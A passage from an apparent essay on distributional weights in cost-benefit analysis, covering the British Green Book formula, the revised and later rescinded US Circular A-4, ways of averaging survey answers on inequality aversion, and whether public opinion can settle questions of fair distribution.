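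This fits common opinion better than any value of α does, but the weights apply only to small changes around an existing tax system, so they don't provide the complete ranking of allocations that Bergson and Arrow wanted. They can also give effect to prejudice. If most people think that members of some minority deserve less, a survey will produce a lower weight for them. An analyst can, and surely should, refuse to let weights depend on race or religion, but her reason for doing so has to come from outside the survey.

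### Official weights in Britain and the United States

A technical paper for Britain's Department for Transport defines a distributional weight as the utility a person gains from an extra pound, multiplied by a "policy" weight that the government puts on that person's utility. As in the condition of equal social value, only the policy weight is an ethical choice.

Official formulas concentrate on how much an extra pound adds to utility. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the guidance that British officials use to appraise spending proposals, gives each group a weight of

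(national median income ÷ the group's median income)^1.3,

with incomes adjusted for the size and make-up of households. The exponent of 1.3 is an estimate of the elasticity of the marginal utility of income. Since the formula adds nothing for the government's own priorities, it in effect counts everyone's utility equally, as a utilitarian would. Officials who use the weights must show the unweighted results as well. The current edition dates from February 2026, according to HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025 one year on* (2026).

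In November 2023, the US Office of Management and Budget adopted a formula of the same form, with an elasticity of 1.4, when it revised Circular A-4, its guidance on analyzing regulations. At that elasticity, a dollar to a household with half the reference income counts 2^1.4, or about 2.64, times as much as a dollar to a household at the reference income. A dollar to a household with twice the reference income counts about 0.38 times as much.

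Suppose a regulation costs households at the reference income a total of $100 and benefits households on half that income by a total of $40. An unweighted analysis shows a loss of $60. Weighting with an elasticity of 1.4 raises the benefit to $106, so the regulation passes, but the British elasticity of 1.3 raises it only to $98, so the regulation fails.

Such small differences between elasticities matter because estimates vary much more widely. Freeman and Groom collect estimates from several sources, including a survey they ran for their review.

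| Source of the elasticity | Elasticity | Value of a pound at half the reference income |
|---|---|---|
| Median of all answers to the review's survey | 1 | 2.00 |
| Reported life satisfaction in UK households | 1.32 | 2.50 |
| Median of the experts in the review's survey | 1.4 | 2.64 |
| UK tax schedule, assuming equal sacrifice | 1.515 | 2.86 |
| UK demand for insurance | 2.19 | 4.56 |

They recommend 1.25, which matches none of these figures, and call it a "deliberate social calibration". They give less importance to evidence from insurance, for example, because it shows how people handle their own risks, not how they think society should treat rich and poor. They also propose using the same number to compare people living now and to compare the present with a richer future, but acknowledge that these are different questions and that sharing a number is a convention adopted for simplicity.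 The Treasury is free to reject the recommendation.

The American weights were controversial from the start. Equitable Growth (2023), a research organisation in Washington, supported them in a comment on the draft. It noted that when the government proposed in 2019 to restrict eligibility for food assistance, the official analysis recorded billions of dollars in lost benefits only as a transfer from the recipients to the government. Such a transfer cancels out when every dollar counts equally, but it is a net loss if a dollar matters more to a poor household than to the average taxpayer.

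The economist Kenkel objected that the draft no longer described standard cost-benefit analysis, which measures efficiency. The draft's distributional weights did depart from the standard method, but that method's equal weights are also an ethical choice, so its age alone doesn't show that it is better.

*Improving Distributional Analysis in Regulatory Evaluation* (2025) notes that the revised Circular A-4 allowed agencies to use weights. The Circular applied to proposed regulations from 1 March 2024, but *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* records that the Office of Management and Budget rescinded it in February 2025, under a new administration, and reinstated the 2003 version. As of 2026, therefore, Britain has official weights and the United States does not.

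### Whose answers, and which average

Even if everyone agreed to let the public choose α, someone would have to decide how to combine the answers. If three citizens favour values of 0, 0.5 and 4, the median is 0.5 and the mean is 1.5.

One could also average the weights that these values imply. If Ann has twice Ben's utility, the three citizens think an extra unit of utility for Ben is worth 1, 1.41 and 16 units for Ann. The average is 6.1, which corresponds to an α of 2.6. But if we instead measure the worth of a unit for Ann in units for Ben, the weights are 1, 0.71 and 0.06, and their average corresponds to an α of only 0.76.

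| Way of combining the three answers | α | Best division for Ann and Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.5 | 61–39 |
| Average weight, in units for Ann | 2.6 | 35–65 |
| Average weight, in units for Ben | 0.76 | 55–45 |
| Mean of α | 1.5 | 43–57 |

The median has an advantage here because it gives the same answer whichever way we express the weights. Layard and Oparina preferred it "for ethical and political reasons", in line with the idea that the median voter's view should decide. But it doesn't reflect how far the third citizen is from the others, and would still be 0.5 if she favoured 0.6 instead of 4. Whether a strongly egalitarian minority should pull the result towards its own view is a question about fair representation that we can't settle with statistics. And there may be no median once people disagree about luck and merit as well as about α, because their opinions no longer lie along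 a single scale.

The choice of whose answers to include matters just as much. Leaving out respondents who said that the life-satisfaction questions made no sense seems sensible and would raise α, but it would also give better-educated respondents more influence, because they were more likely to find the questions clear. In the review for the Treasury, using only the experts' answers instead of all respondents' would raise the value of a pound at half the reference income from 2.00 to 2.64. Experts may have thought harder about the question, but it isn't obvious that this entitles them to a larger say in how a country shares its income.

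Some choices of average depend less on values than they seem to. The British formula represents a group by its median income. In Freeman and Groom's illustration, which resembles the UK income distribution, this gives the poorest fifth a weight of about 3.4 if we measure incomes against the national mean. The average of the members' individual weights is about 4.1, because the very poorest have much higher weights than the rest. Once we accept the formula, the right figure depends on who benefits from a project, such as a new bus route. The larger figure is right if everyone in the group benefits equally, and the smaller one if the benefits go to people near the middle of the group.

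### From what people think to what is right

Suppose a perfect survey found that most people in Britain put α at 0.5. Robbins's argument from "ought" implies that someone who thinks α should be 2 could accept this finding without changing her mind. Layard and Oparina themselves say that the question is ethical and has no scientific answer, though they also describe their weights as "ethically grounded". Basing policy on the survey requires the further premise that governments ought to follow the median citizen's view of distribution.

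The premise is respectable and close to Arrow's reason for wanting the social ranking to come from citizens. But it supports a claim about who should decide, not about which division is best. If weights were right simply because most people held them, the same lottery winnings could be unfair in Norway and fair in China. A reformer who wanted to give the poor more weight than her neighbours do would also be wrong by definition until most of them agreed with her. One can avoid these conclusions by saying that each government should respect its own citizens' views, whether or not those views are correct.

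That defence makes it harder to explain why a survey should have the authority. British voters elect the Parliament that sets taxes and can remove it, but they have never agreed to be bound by the answers 2,068 people gave on a scale from 0 to 100. If the survey and the tax system imply different weights, as they may well, the democratic argument doesn't clearly favour the survey.

Opinions can still be evidence about what is right when people have thought about the question, understand it and have nothing to gain. Spectator experiments do well on the last condition, which is a good reason to take them more seriously than a vote by Ann and Ben on their own tax rate. But many of the opinions depend on beliefs that may be false. In the 60-country study, people tended to believe that luck contributes more than merit to inequality. A meritocrat who believes this has a reason to support a good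 deal of redistribution, and would lose much of that reason if research showed that effort mattered more. The weights a survey records for her will reflect any mistakes she makes about the economy.

An analyst can also report what a minister would have to believe for a policy to pass. In the example of the regulation that costs $100 and brings poorer households $40, the weighted benefit exceeds the cost if the elasticity is above about 1.32. The minister only has to decide whether a dollar is worth at least two and a half times as much to a household on half the reference income, without choosing an exact elasticity. She can then defend that decision to the people who pay the $100.
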